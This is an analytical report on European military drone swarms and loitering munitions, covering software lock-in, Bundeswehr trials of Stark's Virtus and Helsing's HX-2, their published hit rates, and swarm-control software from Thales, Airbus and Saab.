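The value of software like Auterion's to an army depends on how the army expects to buy drones. Linus Terhorst, a research fellow at RUSI, argues for open architectures, in which one software system accepts drones and sensors from any manufacturer that supports its interfaces.

Part of Terhorst's argument is that NATO forces, which already pass targets to one another, will want their swarms to do the same, so that a British drone could attack what a German one has found. A common interface would let the two drones exchange data, but if one country's software identifies a vehicle as a rocket launcher and the other's identifies it as a crane, someone would still have to decide which is right.

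Most European armies buy only enough drones for training, and some buy fewer, so manufacturers cannot keep large factories busy in peacetime. In a war, companies that normally make civilian goods could switch to drones, but only if they could quickly connect their products to the army's network. Open software also lets a small company build a good airframe without writing swarm software. Airlogix and Auterion divide the work this way.

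In a closed system, one company supplies both the drones and the software that controls them. Terhorst grants that this can produce better performance within a single family of products. The company can tune its software to the exact motors, cameras and radios in its drones. An open system has to work with many more combinations. Three airframes, each with a choice of two cameras and two radios, make 12 versions to test, and an update that helps one may cause problems in another. An army that plans to buy a single model in large numbers may do better with a closed system, at least until that model's factory falls behind or a competitor builds something better.

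Open software can still leave an army dependent on whoever supplies it. For example, the launcher that Auterion introduced in October 2026 stores drones in tubes, keeps them charged and sends them software updates. It accepts models from Rheinmetall, SkyFall, DeltaQuad, Airlogix and others, so customers can change drone suppliers without replacing the launcher, as CPM Defence Network's *Auterion Nemyx* (2026) explains. But the launcher and the swarm software both come from Auterion, so an army that replaced all its drones would still depend on the company, even if it raised its prices or fell behind its competitors.

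Terhorst calls this risk vendor lock-in and describes two ways to limit it. The British government has paid companies to develop combat management systems but kept the intellectual property, and it periodically makes the supplier compete again for the contract. A government can also fund a public research institute to develop the software. Both approaches require engineers whom governments often lack, and research budgets are easy to cut. Terhorst therefore leans toward letting companies pay for development while governments set standards for modular systems and regularly reopen the competition.

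For swarms, such a standard would have to cover the messages that drones send one another. In Munich, Auterion sent the swarm's video and mission data to ATAK, a map program for soldiers, and made them available to other command software in a standard format. This lets an army choose its own command software, but it does not let another company's swarm software control the drones. Without a common standard for that control too, a competitor that won the next contract could be unable to coordinate the thousands of drones the army had already bought.

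## Stark and Quantum Systems in the German army's trial

Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have written some of this connecting software themselves. Their program, C2-UMS Bw, links drones and weapons from different makers, along with each maker's own control software. In a 2026 exercise, the Bundeswehr used it with a chain of German systems that could find and attack a target. Vector, a reconnaissance drone from Quantum Systems of Munich, searched for the target, and Virtus, a loitering munition from the Berlin start-up Stark, struck it. Stark's command software, Minerva, connected the two.

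### The exercise at Ohrdruf

The Bundeswehr Planning Office announced that it had tested reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions together at the Ohrdruf training area, in central Germany, against stationary and moving targets. SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026) reprints the announcement, dated 28 April, with a photo whose file name suggests a date of 22 April. The announcement names no companies. Stark's press release names Vector, Minerva and Virtus but gives no place or date. It opens in almost the same words as the Bundeswehr's text and gives the same target year, 2027, so the two very probably describe the same exercise.

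Neither text gives the number of drones, operators or hits. The Planning Office called the results "positive", and Stark wrote that the systems "perform reliably in battlefield conditions". It is unclear whether those conditions included jamming, which the Planning Office mentions only as something the design should withstand.

Ohrdruf was the second round of tests. The first took place in early December 2025 at the Army Combat Training Center in the Altmark region, with more than ten companies, according to SPARTANAT's *Testing drone swarms* (2025). Stark and Quantum Systems had already said in August 2025 that they had successfully linked their reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions in Ukraine, according to Table.Media's *Drone manufacturer Quantum Systems and Stark present new defense system* (2025). The Ohrdruf exercise added the Bundeswehr's own software and a German chain of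 command.

Accounts differ on which software had overall control. Defence Blog describes Minerva as the backbone of the exercise, while the Planning Office calls C2-UMS a central element and does not mention Minerva. Both could be right, because the Bundeswehr designed C2-UMS to work on top of manufacturers' programs. If so, the Bundeswehr has adopted one of Terhorst's remedies for vendor lock-in, government ownership of the software that connects the systems. It could then replace Stark's munition and Minerva with a competitor's products and keep C2-UMS.

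### From detection to strike

The Planning Office's description covers the later steps of the attack better than the early ones. In the table, "probably" marks steps where neither the Bundeswehr nor Stark has specified the division of labor.

| Step | Person or software |
|---|---|
| Choose the area to search | Probably a person |
| Fly Vector over the area and film it | Probably software, with a person supervising |
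| Pick out a possible target in the pictures | Probably software |
| Pass the target to a Virtus circling nearby | Software, over a data link |
| Decide whether to attack | A person, who sees the target on a screen |
| Fly to the target and dive into it | Software, without a radio link if necessary |

A human authorizes the strike in the fifth step. According to the Planning Office, the munition circles until the operator sends it against a target, and only then can it act alone. Some press accounts are less clear about the human role. Defence Blog writes of software that can "authorize and direct the strike", and UNN's *The AFU may receive AI-powered drone swarms*, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, describes "automatic detection and destruction of objects".

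The Planning Office wrote only that the system displays the target. It did not say whether the operator sees live video from Vector or a symbol on a map. With live video, the operator could check whether the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank, which a symbol would not allow.

Moving targets make the last step harder. The Jerusalem Post, citing Stark's website, gives Virtus a cruising speed of 120 kilometers an hour. At that speed, it needs five minutes to fly 10 kilometers, and in that time a truck traveling at 30 kilometers an hour covers 2.5 kilometers. Vector could keep sending the truck's new position, but jamming might cut that link. Virtus would then have to find the truck again with its own target recognition, and it might mistake another truck for it. The Planning Office reported successful attacks on moving targets but didn't explain which method the drones used.

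### No published times

One of the exercise's main aims was to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, but neither the Bundeswehr nor Stark published any times. Rheinmetall's LUNA NG reconnaissance drone flew in the Altmark tests. In ASDNews' *Rheinmetall Drone LUNA NG Demos its Capabilities in the Bundeswehr's New Reconnaissance* (2026), Rheinmetall listed "time savings" among the results, but the list does not quantify them.

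Defence Blog suggests that such a system cuts the process to "seconds rather than minutes". This is the site's own comment, not a test result. Software can pass on a target's position in a second, but Virtus covers only 2 kilometers in a minute of cruising, so it can strike within seconds only if it is already almost overhead.

A Virtus drone uses up its battery while it waits over an area for a target. ntv's *Bundeswehr erhält bald Virtus-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) gives a maximum flight time of 75 minutes and a range of 130 kilometers. At cruising speed, the drone reaches an area 50 kilometers away in 25 minutes and can wait there for 50. At 130 kilometers, it can wait only about ten minutes. The system probably saves time compared with requesting artillery through several headquarters, but most of the saving comes from launching the munition before anyone has found a target.

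### A chain more than a swarm

Stark titled its press release "STARK performs drone swarms in Bundeswehr Exercise". The Bundeswehr has also used the word "swarm", though in December it said more cautiously that it was beginning to develop the ability to use "swarm networks".

The exercise, as described, does not meet the strict definition of a swarm. Vector and Virtus exchange information, but they don't need to divide the task between themselves because Vector carries the camera for searching and Virtus carries the warhead. The decision to attack also goes through an operator. The systems work as a linked pair, or several such pairs, more like an artillery observer and a gun than Tollast's search party.

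It could still have been a swarm if, for example, several Virtus drones had divided the targets among themselves or one had taken over when another failed, but neither the Planning Office nor Stark reported anything of the kind. An earlier Bundeswehr study, KITU 2, came closer to the strict meaning of "swarm". Inside Unmanned Systems' *Airbus and Quantum Systems Make Progress in Autonomous Swarm Technology* reported that the study was meant to let a few operators control large swarms, and that it ended in August 2024 with Airbus and Quantum Systems flying seven AI-controlled drones at Manching in Bavaria.

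Coordination among the munitions would be useful because many of them will miss. The Bundeswehr apparently expects a hit rate of at least 25 percent in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). At exactly 25 percent, an army would have to send eight munitions at one target for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, assuming independent results (1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90). If the eight attacked one at a time and the rest turned to other targets after the first hit, an average of 3.6 would be used on the first target. This would require the drones or their command software to recognize when a target has been destroyed, which is hard to do from the air when a tank is damaged but not burning.

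### Four misses in 2025

Six months before Ohrdruf, Virtus had performed poorly for two armies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Virtus had missed its target in all four attempts, two in Germany and two in Kenya.

According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, three people who watched the German trial said that a drone veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into woods. One of them called the day "a disaster for Stark". A few days later, at the British army exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya, Virtus missed twice more, and another battery caught fire on impact. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* cites a person who said that Stark had brought four drones and launched two, and that both missed "considerably".

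Stark's German competitor Helsing took part in both trials and made 17 hits in Kenya and five in Germany, according to the Financial Times's sources. The Jerusalem Post does not give the number of attempts, so Helsing's hit rate cannot be calculated from these figures. Its hits still make it harder to attribute Stark's results to the weather or the ranges.

DroneXL (2025) called the outcome a "catastrophic public failure", but four misses are too few to show whether Virtus was mediocre or useless. They are good evidence that it was not yet reliable, since a drone that hits half the time would miss four times in a row in only one series out of 16. A drone that hits a quarter of the time, apparently the Bundeswehr's minimum for combat, would do so in almost one series out of three. That comparison is also generous to Stark, since a demonstration should be easier than combat.

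Stark did not deny the misses in the replies these outlets quote. In a written statement, it presented failure as a method: "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times." Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* reports that a spokesperson called the trials experimental and said the company had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya. This fits with two launches at targets only if the other missions were something else, such as flights without an attack.

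The company's defense has some merit. Crashing prototypes is a normal and fairly cheap way to find faults, and more than a dozen people involved in the exercise told Resilience Media that such failures were part of the process. But a hundred crashes are hard to judge without the number of flights. Stark had also given the public a different impression when its chief executive, Uwe Horstmann, told the broadcaster NTV of feedback that Virtus was "among the absolute top performers". And two people told the Financial Times that Stark had refused to let soldiers fly the drones, an odd restriction at an event meant to collect soldiers' experience.

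The spokesperson said that Stark's system in Ukraine used a reconnaissance drone to find the target and a separate munition to strike it, and that the company was still adapting the German and British versions. If Virtus had to work without a reconnaissance drone in the 2025 trials, its task was easier at Ohrdruf, where the chain included one.

### Results since then

A record of hits would be the best answer to the Financial Times. Virtus has since passed several tests, but few figures from them are public. dpa's *Successful test of German drone weapon “Virtus”* (2025) reported that its warhead pierced more than 800 millimeters of armor steel at a Bavarian test range in December 2025. But the problem in Kenya had been reaching the target, not damaging it. The German parliament's budget committee approved a first order from Stark and Helsing in February 2026, before the Ohrdruf exercise,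 according to dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026).

The more relevant tests came that autumn. By early September the Bundeswehr had apparently completed a first series of tests with live warheads, and in October hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite* (2026) described the formal testing of Virtus and of Helsing's HX-2 as nearly finished. The German procurement office said both drones passed live-fire trials in November (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). A customer's test is much better evidence than a company's press release, although the procurement office had already been committed to the purchase for nine months.

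Later that month, the Bundeswehr's 45th Armored Brigade tested about 100 Virtus and HX-2 drones at Rūdninkai in Lithuania. *Bundeswehr testet taktischen Einsatz von Kamikaze-Drohnen an der NATO-Nordostflanke* (Wiegold, 2026) describes a demonstration there for members of parliament. The munitions circled out of sight and earshot, then dived at tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. Vector drones, which the Bundeswehr calls Falke, supplied the target data. For the first time, soldiers controlled the drones instead of company employees, which addresses one of the complaints about Kenya.

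The conditions were still undemanding. Most of the drones carried plaster instead of explosives, and they did not use their full range of more than 100 kilometers because Belarus is only about 20 kilometers away. The vehicles counted as destroyed under the rules of the exercise, and Wiegold does not give the number of hits or misses. The army also had a reason to impress its guests, because parliament had attached conditions to future purchases.

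By then, software was doing more of the work. Wiegold reports that AI already helped find and assign targets, and Helsing said it had used its new program, Clarity, for this. Assigning targets to several munitions at once would bring the system closer to a swarm, though one with a central coordinator. A person is supposed to keep final control, but Wiegold considers it an open question whether that will be possible in combat once the link to the drone is disrupted.

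In early December, members of a Danish reconnaissance regiment became the first in their country's armed forces to complete operator training on Stark's Virtus, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

The Bundeswehr aims to give the 45th Armored Brigade a working reconnaissance and strike system in 2027. With munitions that have passed their trials and soldiers who can operate them, that looks achievable for one brigade. The rest of the army will take longer. A new drone regiment is due to take on its first tasks in 2027 but not to be fully ready until 2029, according to the Bundeswehr's *Das Heer stellt ein Regiment für unbemannte Systeme auf* (2026).

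## Helsing's HX-2 strike drone and its record in Ukraine

The German brigade in Lithuania is due to receive Helsing's HX-2 as well as Virtus, another loitering munition. The HX-2 did much better than Virtus in the 2025 trials and has already flown against Russian forces. Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict* that it weighs 12 kilograms, including a 4-kilogram payload, and can fly up to 100 kilometers. Its top speed is 220 kilometers an hour, so a flight of that length takes at least 27 minutes.

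Helsing's co-founder Niklas Köhler explained an attack to journalists soon after the 2025 trials. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reprints an account of the briefing, with these steps:

1. A reconnaissance drone or another observer finds a target, and the HX-2 receives its coordinates and a short description, such as "main battle tank in position".
2. The operator gives the order to launch.
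3. The drone flies to the area and looks for the target on its own.
4. The operator confirms that the drone has found the right target.
5. The drone attacks without further help.

Köhler said the drone's last three seconds of flight determine whether it hits. At top speed it covers about 180 meters in that time, and it has to correct for the target's movement and for wind that changes near the ground. Helsing had destroyed about 30 drones a week for roughly two years, or some 3,000, and used the data to build a simulator that trains the software. The drone will still miss if a tank crew fires a smoke grenade and drives off, because it cannot see the tank move.

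### What Helsing promised

The company made its broadest claims when it unveiled the drone on 2 December 2024. Helsing (2024) promised a range of up to 100 kilometers, "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance" and "full human control and oversight". It also wrote that one operator could control several HX-2s as a swarm using Helsing's Altra software. The same month, Janes quoted company information describing the drone as "immune" to electronic warfare.

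Helsing's claims that the HX-2 is immune to jamming and that a human stays in control are hard to reconcile. If jamming cuts the link before the operator confirms a target, the drone must either abandon the attack or select a target itself. Janes took the immunity claim to mean that an HX-2 could still search for, identify and engage targets without a link. New Atlas reported Helsing's assurance that a person always controls "critical decisions". Both can be true only if the operator approves a target before the link fails and the drone then finds that target again.

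In July 2025, Helsing's vice-president of sales, Simon Brünjes, told journalists that the HX-2 had automatic target recognition but that Ukraine would not use it, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. In February 2026, company representatives at a German trade fair again stressed "human in the loop" control, in which a person must approve each strike, according to *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026).

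The claim that the HX-2 can swarm depends on Altra, Helsing's command software. According to Helsing's undated product page, *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, Altra combines data from reconnaissance drones and human spotters into one picture of the targets and suggests which weapon should attack each one. An operator can then time the strikes of several drones or send enough of them to overwhelm a defense.

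Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, adds that Altra will generate plans for swarms, and soldiers will then prepare and launch the swarms. A Helsing manager said this would make missions about ten times faster than when one operator flies one drone and reviews its pictures after the mission, which is a slow method. Helsing's descriptions do not make clear how much the drones could replan among themselves if they lost contact with the ground station.

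### Where the low figures come from

Only 25 percent of HX-2s launched in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit, according to an internal German Defense Ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. Bloomberg saw the presentation and reported the figure on 19 January 2026, and Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) summarizes that report. Espreso does not give the number of attempts, so the figure could mean one launch in four or 25 in 100. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult.

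The presentation also covered missing software. The HX-2 was supposed to have midcourse guidance for the flight to the area, visual target acquisition for finding the target, and terminal guidance. Espreso writes that the drones did not have all these features installed, while Kyiv Post writes that they lacked all the AI components the features needed. It is therefore unclear whether some or all of the software was missing.

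The 36 percent hit rate comes from a different source, a Ukrainian document that the German Defense Ministry received and the German newspaper Die Welt reported on early in 2026. According to Militarnyi's *WELT*, the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases. The document listed unstable video and limited target acquisition among the causes of the misses. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* adds that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly dangerously close to identify a target and lost drones before they could strike. The test flights took place in 2025, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

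Five hits in fourteen cases are too few data to give a precise hit rate; the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 65 percent. Defense officials and company representatives also said the data came from an earlier configuration of the drone.

Five people familiar with the drones told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the link to the operator. The missing software probably made this worse, because without terminal guidance a pilot has to steer by video until impact, a weakness the AI was meant to remove. The low figures are therefore good evidence that Helsing sent an unfinished product to the front, but weaker evidence about how well the finished software resists jamming.

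### Why the two rates should stay separate

A launch rate is the share of attempted launches that get a drone into the air. A hit rate is the share of attacks that hit the target, which depends on what counts as an attack. The Spectator Australia's *The German army’s drones disaster* (2026) gives the two rates one after the other, without the number of flights, and later writes simply that the HX-2 "has failed to launch".

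The 25 percent launch rate and the 36 percent hit rate cannot be reliably combined, because the published accounts do not establish whether the 14 cases behind the hit rate include failed launches. If all 14 drones were in flight, and both figures describe the same tests, a drone on the catapult would have had a 9 percent chance of hitting its target (0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09). If the 14 cases include failed launches, multiplying the rates would count those failures twice. In that case the two figures also could not describe the same tests, because only three or four of the 14 drones would have taken off, fewer than the five that hit.

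One mission near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, shows how launch and hit rates depend on what is counted. DW's reporter watched a crew try to launch an HX-2, but the motor did not start. The second attempt worked, but then the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew aborted the flight. The launch rate was 50 percent per attempt, or 100 percent per drone. The hit rate was zero if the aborted flight counts as an attack. If it doesn't, there is no hit rate because there were no attacks.

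A crew can try again with a drone that fails to leave the catapult, but one that misses its target is usually lost. A better catapult would raise the launch rate but wouldn't improve the camera.

### Helsing's reply and Ukraine's orders

Helsing (2026) responded on the day Bloomberg published, writing that more than six Ukrainian units wanted to order the HX-2 and that the unit that had tested it had requested over 1,000 more. The company said that Ukraine had approved the drone for frontline use and listed it in an official central ordering system, and that it was delivering several hundred a month. Helsing also disputed the launch rate and called the hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", but did not publish its own figure for either.

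The statement cited hit rates close to 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. That fits the 22 hits the Financial Times's sources described, but it does not refute the Ukrainian document, because a drone that does well on a test range can still do badly against an enemy trying to jam it.

A Helsing spokesperson told The Defense Post that Bloomberg's main source was "unapproved and unverified". The German ministry also said that its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation. This makes the document less authoritative, though an internal paper can be more candid than an approved one. The spokesperson also said that Ukraine's army had ordered more than 1,000 drones, while the January statement mentioned only a request, which a unit can make before anyone has agreed to pay.

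Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had suspended new orders and that Germany, which funds the drones, did not plan another order until Ukraine showed renewed interest. Ukraine's Defense Ministry declined to comment. Helsing's monthly deliveries are consistent with this report if they came from earlier contracts. In June 2026, razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* still described the orders as frozen.

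Ukrainian demand for the HX-2 was growing by October, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*. Rozouvan's unnamed source in the defense industry said Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the past year. The source's explanation for the demand is plausible: the HX-2 does not need Starlink, the satellite internet service, while some other drones depend on it and cannot reach targets near the city of Donetsk, where Russia jams it.

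But the source spoke of "our end-users", which suggests someone on the selling side. According to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express cautioned that independent sources could not easily confirm the claims. They are also hard to reconcile with Helsing's own statement, in DW's July article, that the HX-2 had not flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment. Either most of the missions came after that statement, or thousands of missions were still not enough for Helsing to judge its own drone. Even thousands would be modest by Ukrainian standards. 24 Канал notes that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, an American loitering munition, in the summer of 2026 alone.

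### Better results in 2026

The Pokrovsk crew hit a truck on its next mission, in better weather. The unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the plywood HF-1, had also started badly but now hit more than 50 percent of its targets in the area because the company had responded to feedback. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a video by the state-owned outlet UNITED24 Media in which soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade gave a higher figure for the HX-2, about 80 percent of launched drones. That figure excludes drones that failed to launch, and soldiers who want more drones have little reason to criticize the supplier in a government video.

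The most detailed result comes from a US Army exercise in Lithuania. UNITED24 Media, citing the American outlet Axios, reports that 15 of 17 drones engaged their targets successfully, a rate of 88 percent, and the other two narrowly missed. In the Ukrainian tests, the figure was 5 of 14. If the true hit rate had been the same in both, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Probably the drone had improved, the conditions were easier, or both. Soldiers told Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, that the HX-2 could find and track targets even under jamming. It is unclear whether the army or Helsing counted the hits.

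In September and October, the HX-2 took part in three weeks of tests in Portugal under the European Defence Agency. Helsing told Rozouvan that the drone achieved a "100% strike rate", including against moving targets, while jammers blocked satellite navigation all the way to the target. The company did not say how many drones that involved. The result supports the claim that the drone can navigate without satellites, but the main complaint from Ukraine had been about the radio link to the operator.

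The German live-fire tests in November add only limited evidence. Höller reports that they covered only the final approach and the warhead's effect, and that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates.

These results make it likely that the HX-2 has improved since 2025, but how much better it is in combat remains unknown. In late April 2026, DW asked Helsing for the drone's current hit rate and did not get an answer.

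### No public swarm attack

Helsing does not appear to have publicly shown several HX-2s coordinating an attack, so there is no number to compare with the 18 drones in the Vesti summary. The HX-2 swarm image in New Atlas is a company rendering. The 17 drones in Lithuania may have flown one at a time. Near Pokrovsk, a single HX-2 required a pilot, a navigator, a technician and an electrician.

The closest thing to a public swarm demonstration was the November event for members of the German parliament, where HX-2 and Virtus munitions dived at armored vehicles. Several drones took part, but the public accounts don't show that they divided the targets among themselves.

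The Pokrovsk crew's commander, call sign Black, said the HX-2 could identify targets independently but could not detect whether a target had already been destroyed. A swarm would also need to detect this to move on to other targets after a hit.

Helsing's Clarity program, which the company said it used in the demonstration to help find and assign targets, would cover the step before Altra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* that Clarity searches sensor data for military targets, shows them to an operator and prepares the information a weapon needs. Helsing says the operator selects each target and authorizes every transfer to a weapon.

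That rule limits how fast one person can direct a swarm. At 20 seconds per decision, authorizing 18 strikes would take six minutes, during which an HX-2 at top speed covers 22 kilometers. The operator could start while the drones are still on their way, but the first approval would be almost six minutes old when the operator gave the last.

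## Swarm control at Thales, Airbus and Saab

Thales, Airbus and Saab were supplying European armed forces long before Helsing, Stark or Auterion existed, but they have shown less swarm flying in public than some of the start-ups. Airbus flew two drones at its Berlin demonstration in 2026, and Saab's video shows ten. Thales does not appear to have published how many drones it has flown together.

### Thales and its autonomy contracts

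Thales designed its swarm software, SwarmMaster, to address shortages of drone operators and radio frequencies. Thales' *AI-Driven Swarm Control* explains that each operator now steers one drone by radio from start to finish, so an army needs seven operators and seven frequencies for seven drones and can run out of either.

With SwarmMaster, the drones steer themselves. Each carries what Thales calls intelligent agents, programs that choose the drone's next action based on what it senses and what other drones report. Thales' *SwarmMaster Droneteaming* describes the coordination as decentralized and says the drones do not need a permanent data link to the control station.

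Thales lists the operator's safety among the benefits of an intermittent link, probably because a station that transmits all the time reveals its position. This matters for a weapon like Toutatis, Thales's loitering munition. Janes gives its range as 10 kilometers, so its crew has to work well within reach of enemy artillery.

Thales uses "tactical autonomy contracts" to keep a person in charge of drones that are sometimes out of contact. Thales' *SwarmMaster* describes these as levels of autonomy that the operator grants to the swarm as the mission proceeds. For example, an operator might let the drones choose their own routes and follow any vehicle they find, but require approval before they attack.

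This should reduce the operator's workload, because the operator makes one decision for the whole group and the software makes the smaller ones. Thales says the commander can then concentrate on planning the maneuver. But the operator must also judge in advance how much freedom the contracts can safely give the drones. Terms that make sense over an empty forest may be wrong over a village, and an operator who has lost the link cannot change them. Thales has not supported its claims with workload measurements like those from the OFFSET exercise, so it is unclear how much effort the contracts save.

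Thales first demonstrated the approach on 16 October 2024, at a French demonstration day for front-line drone swarms. EDR Magazine's *Thales demonstrates its capacity to deploy drone swarms* (2024) reprints the company's announcement, in which Thales credits the drones with sharing target information, prioritising missions and "analysing enemy intent". The last claim is the most ambitious, because a camera can show three trucks driving west but not whether they are retreating or moving around a flank. Thales did not say how the software judged intent, how often it was right or how many drones were used.

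Thales said operators "remain in charge of the most critical decisions" but did not list them. Attacking is presumably one, since the company describes its AI as "human-in-the-loop". As with Helsing's HX-2, the operator may be out of contact when the drones are ready to attack, so the drones would have to wait or rely on an earlier approval. A person remains in control if that approval names a particular launcher at a particular place, but the software makes much of the choice if it covers any armored vehicle in a valley.

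So far this problem is mostly theoretical. Aviation Week reported in June 2026 that the SwarmMaster flight trials were starting with quadcopters and that loitering munitions could follow. The first planned use is for seven drones, but it is unclear whether seven have flown together.

Thales's product page goes further. It lists attack among the missions and describes Toutatis and two other drones as "already ready" for swarm operations. Both accounts can be true if "ready" means only that the software runs on those drones. Thales also plans a long-range munition with the French drone maker Boreal, and says up to ten could be launched at once for coordinated operations. When the companies announced the project in June 2025, they had a memorandum of understanding and a model.

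Thales intends to sell SwarmMaster from 2027. It is running experiments with the French military and working with them on the scenarios used to train the AI. This collaboration gives Thales a good chance of a first sale in France, where the army has already selected the company's Spy'Ranger reconnaissance drone, but Aviation Week does not mention an order.

### Airbus and the "single brain"

Airbus demonstrated its MARS Autonomy software at the 2026 ILA Berlin Air Show, where two One 150 drones from the Czech manufacturer Primoco flew two surveillance missions with it.

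Airbus described the first mission as "multi-role surveillance", with detection followed by identification. Probably one drone spotted an object and the other took a closer look. The second mission was meant to save time, presumably by having each drone search half the area.

In a real operation, the operator would state only a goal. Airbus's example is an order to find all the surface-to-air missile systems in an area and supply their coordinates and a video. The software then assigns tasks, plans routes, recognizes targets, keeps the drones from colliding and changes the plan when necessary.

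Airbus says the drones share a "distributed intelligence". Thomas Schmitt, who manages the program, compares them to a football team whose players know the goal and do not need a coach to direct every step. He also speaks of "one single brain controlling multiple drones". This does not quite match the comparison to a team, which has many decision-makers with a common plan, because losing a single brain would stop the whole group.

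The swarm is probably closer to a football team than to a "single brain". Airbus' *The brain behind the mission* (2026) describes MARS as a computing architecture on board the aircraft, which would allow each drone to do its own processing. The "single brain" would then be the information the drones share. When one drone finds a missile launcher, the launcher's position also appears in the other's data.

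The other drones "instantly know", as Schmitt puts it, only while their radios work. If jamming separates them, each has only its own aging copy of the shared picture, and two may fly off to inspect the same launcher. Airbus has not explained how the software handles this. The Pentagon's William Roper had already used almost the same image of a shared brain to describe the 103 Perdix drones that flew in 2016.

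The Berlin flight also did not test whether the method works for larger groups, which have far more communication to manage. Airbus says the operations can expand to more drones, and it had already taken part in a seven-drone flight in August 2024, at the end of a Bundeswehr study with Quantum Systems. It claimed only that the Berlin flight was the first live flight of its kind at a major public trade show in Europe. Airbus may have kept the number of drones so low partly for safety near a crowd.

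Two months after the Bundeswehr study, Airbus also flew two Primoco drones in the Czech Republic, with its Mindshare software and an application from Helsing. In February 2026 it called Mindshare the "brain" and MARS the "body", and said it would combine them. At the air show it credited MARS Autonomy and did not mention Mindshare. It is unclear whether MARS Autonomy is Mindshare under a new name, so the Czech flight may not have given Airbus experience with the system shown in Berlin.

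#### Searching is not attacking

Both Berlin missions were for reconnaissance. Airbus mentions "engagement" only as a role that could be added, although it lists suppression of enemy air defenses among possible uses.

An attack requires more than software that searches well. A surveillance drone that mistakes a crane for a missile launcher can fly past again, but a loitering munition can't correct the mistake after it strikes. An attacking group also loses a drone with each strike, while a surveillance team normally gets all of its drones back, so the attacking group has to keep dividing the remaining targets among fewer drones.

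Unarmed drones can still play a large part in a strike by supplying the coordinates that an artillery battery needs to fire at a target such as a missile launcher. The person who decides to shoot may be far from the drone operator and have only the software's output to rely on, so an unarmed drone's mistake in target recognition can still kill people.

Airbus promises that the software makes proposals and the operator gives final authorization for "all critical decisions". The Berlin flights could not test this promise because there was no strike to approve. Airbus also does not say how many people supervised the two drones or whether those people were its employees.

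Airbus scheduled the first operational deployment of MARS on the Primoco One 150 for 2026 but did not name a customer. It later wants to fly MARS on two much larger aircraft, the U740 Valkyrie by 2029 and the U760 Ravenstorm by 2032. The Valkyrie is an uncrewed combat aircraft that would accompany Eurofighter jets. Airbus is developing the link between the uncrewed aircraft and the German Air Force's Eurofighters, starting with an airframe from the American company Kratos. Airbus set the 2026, 2029 and 2032 dates itself, and the plan to fly alongside Eurofighters does not commit anyone to buying a swarm.

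### Saab and the figure of 100

Saab's program was secret until January 2025, when Sweden's defense minister, Pål Jonson, presented it at a conference in Sälen. Saab had developed the software in about a year with the armed forces and Sweden's defense procurement and research agencies. According to Nordic Defence Sector, such projects normally take four or five years.

The claim that one soldier can control up to 100 drones comes from the government. Jennings, in *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*, attributes it to Jonson, and Osborne (2025), in *Saab Unveils Secret Drone Swarming Capability For Swedish Military*, attributes it to defense officials. Saab was more cautious in a written reply to a German defense blog's question about the project. It said a single operator could assign tasks to "one or more swarms", but gave no number. Augen geradeaus!'s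 *DroneWatch* (2025) prints the reply in full.

Saab's chief executive, Micael Johansson, took part in the press conference in Sälen, so the company very probably knew about the figure and accepted it. That makes it believable that the software was designed for 100 drones, but it is not evidence that anyone has flown that many with it. The demonstration video that Gosselin-Malo described shows ten quadcopters sending pictures to operators on the ground.

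"Controlling 100 drones" may mean having fewer than 100 in the air at once. Gosselin-Malo notes that the small drones typical of swarms can fly for only about 30 minutes. According to heise's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*, drones in the Swedish system automatically return to base when their batteries run low and go back out after charging. If charging took an hour, each drone would fly a third of the time, so about 33 of the 100 would be in the air at once. That could still be very useful for watching a stretch of border all day, because the soldier would not have to manage the rotation.

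#### What the drones do

Saab's software runs on different makes of drone, which can have different sensors, payloads and radios. Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech* reports that the software also works on commercial drones. Jonson said the drones "divide the tasks among themselves". If that is accurate, they meet the strict definition of a swarm.

One of those tasks is to maintain the radio connection. Drones at the front can send their data back through others behind them, with spare routes in case one fails. Suppose each radio reaches 3 kilometers and the search area is 9 kilometers away. Two drones, at 3 and 6 kilometers, can bridge the distance, and two more at the same points provide a backup. That leaves six drones to search in a swarm of ten and 96 in a swarm of 100, though four relays would struggle to carry video from all 96. Johansson's description suggests a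 partial solution, in which AI analyzes the sensor data and quickly sends the results to the soldier.

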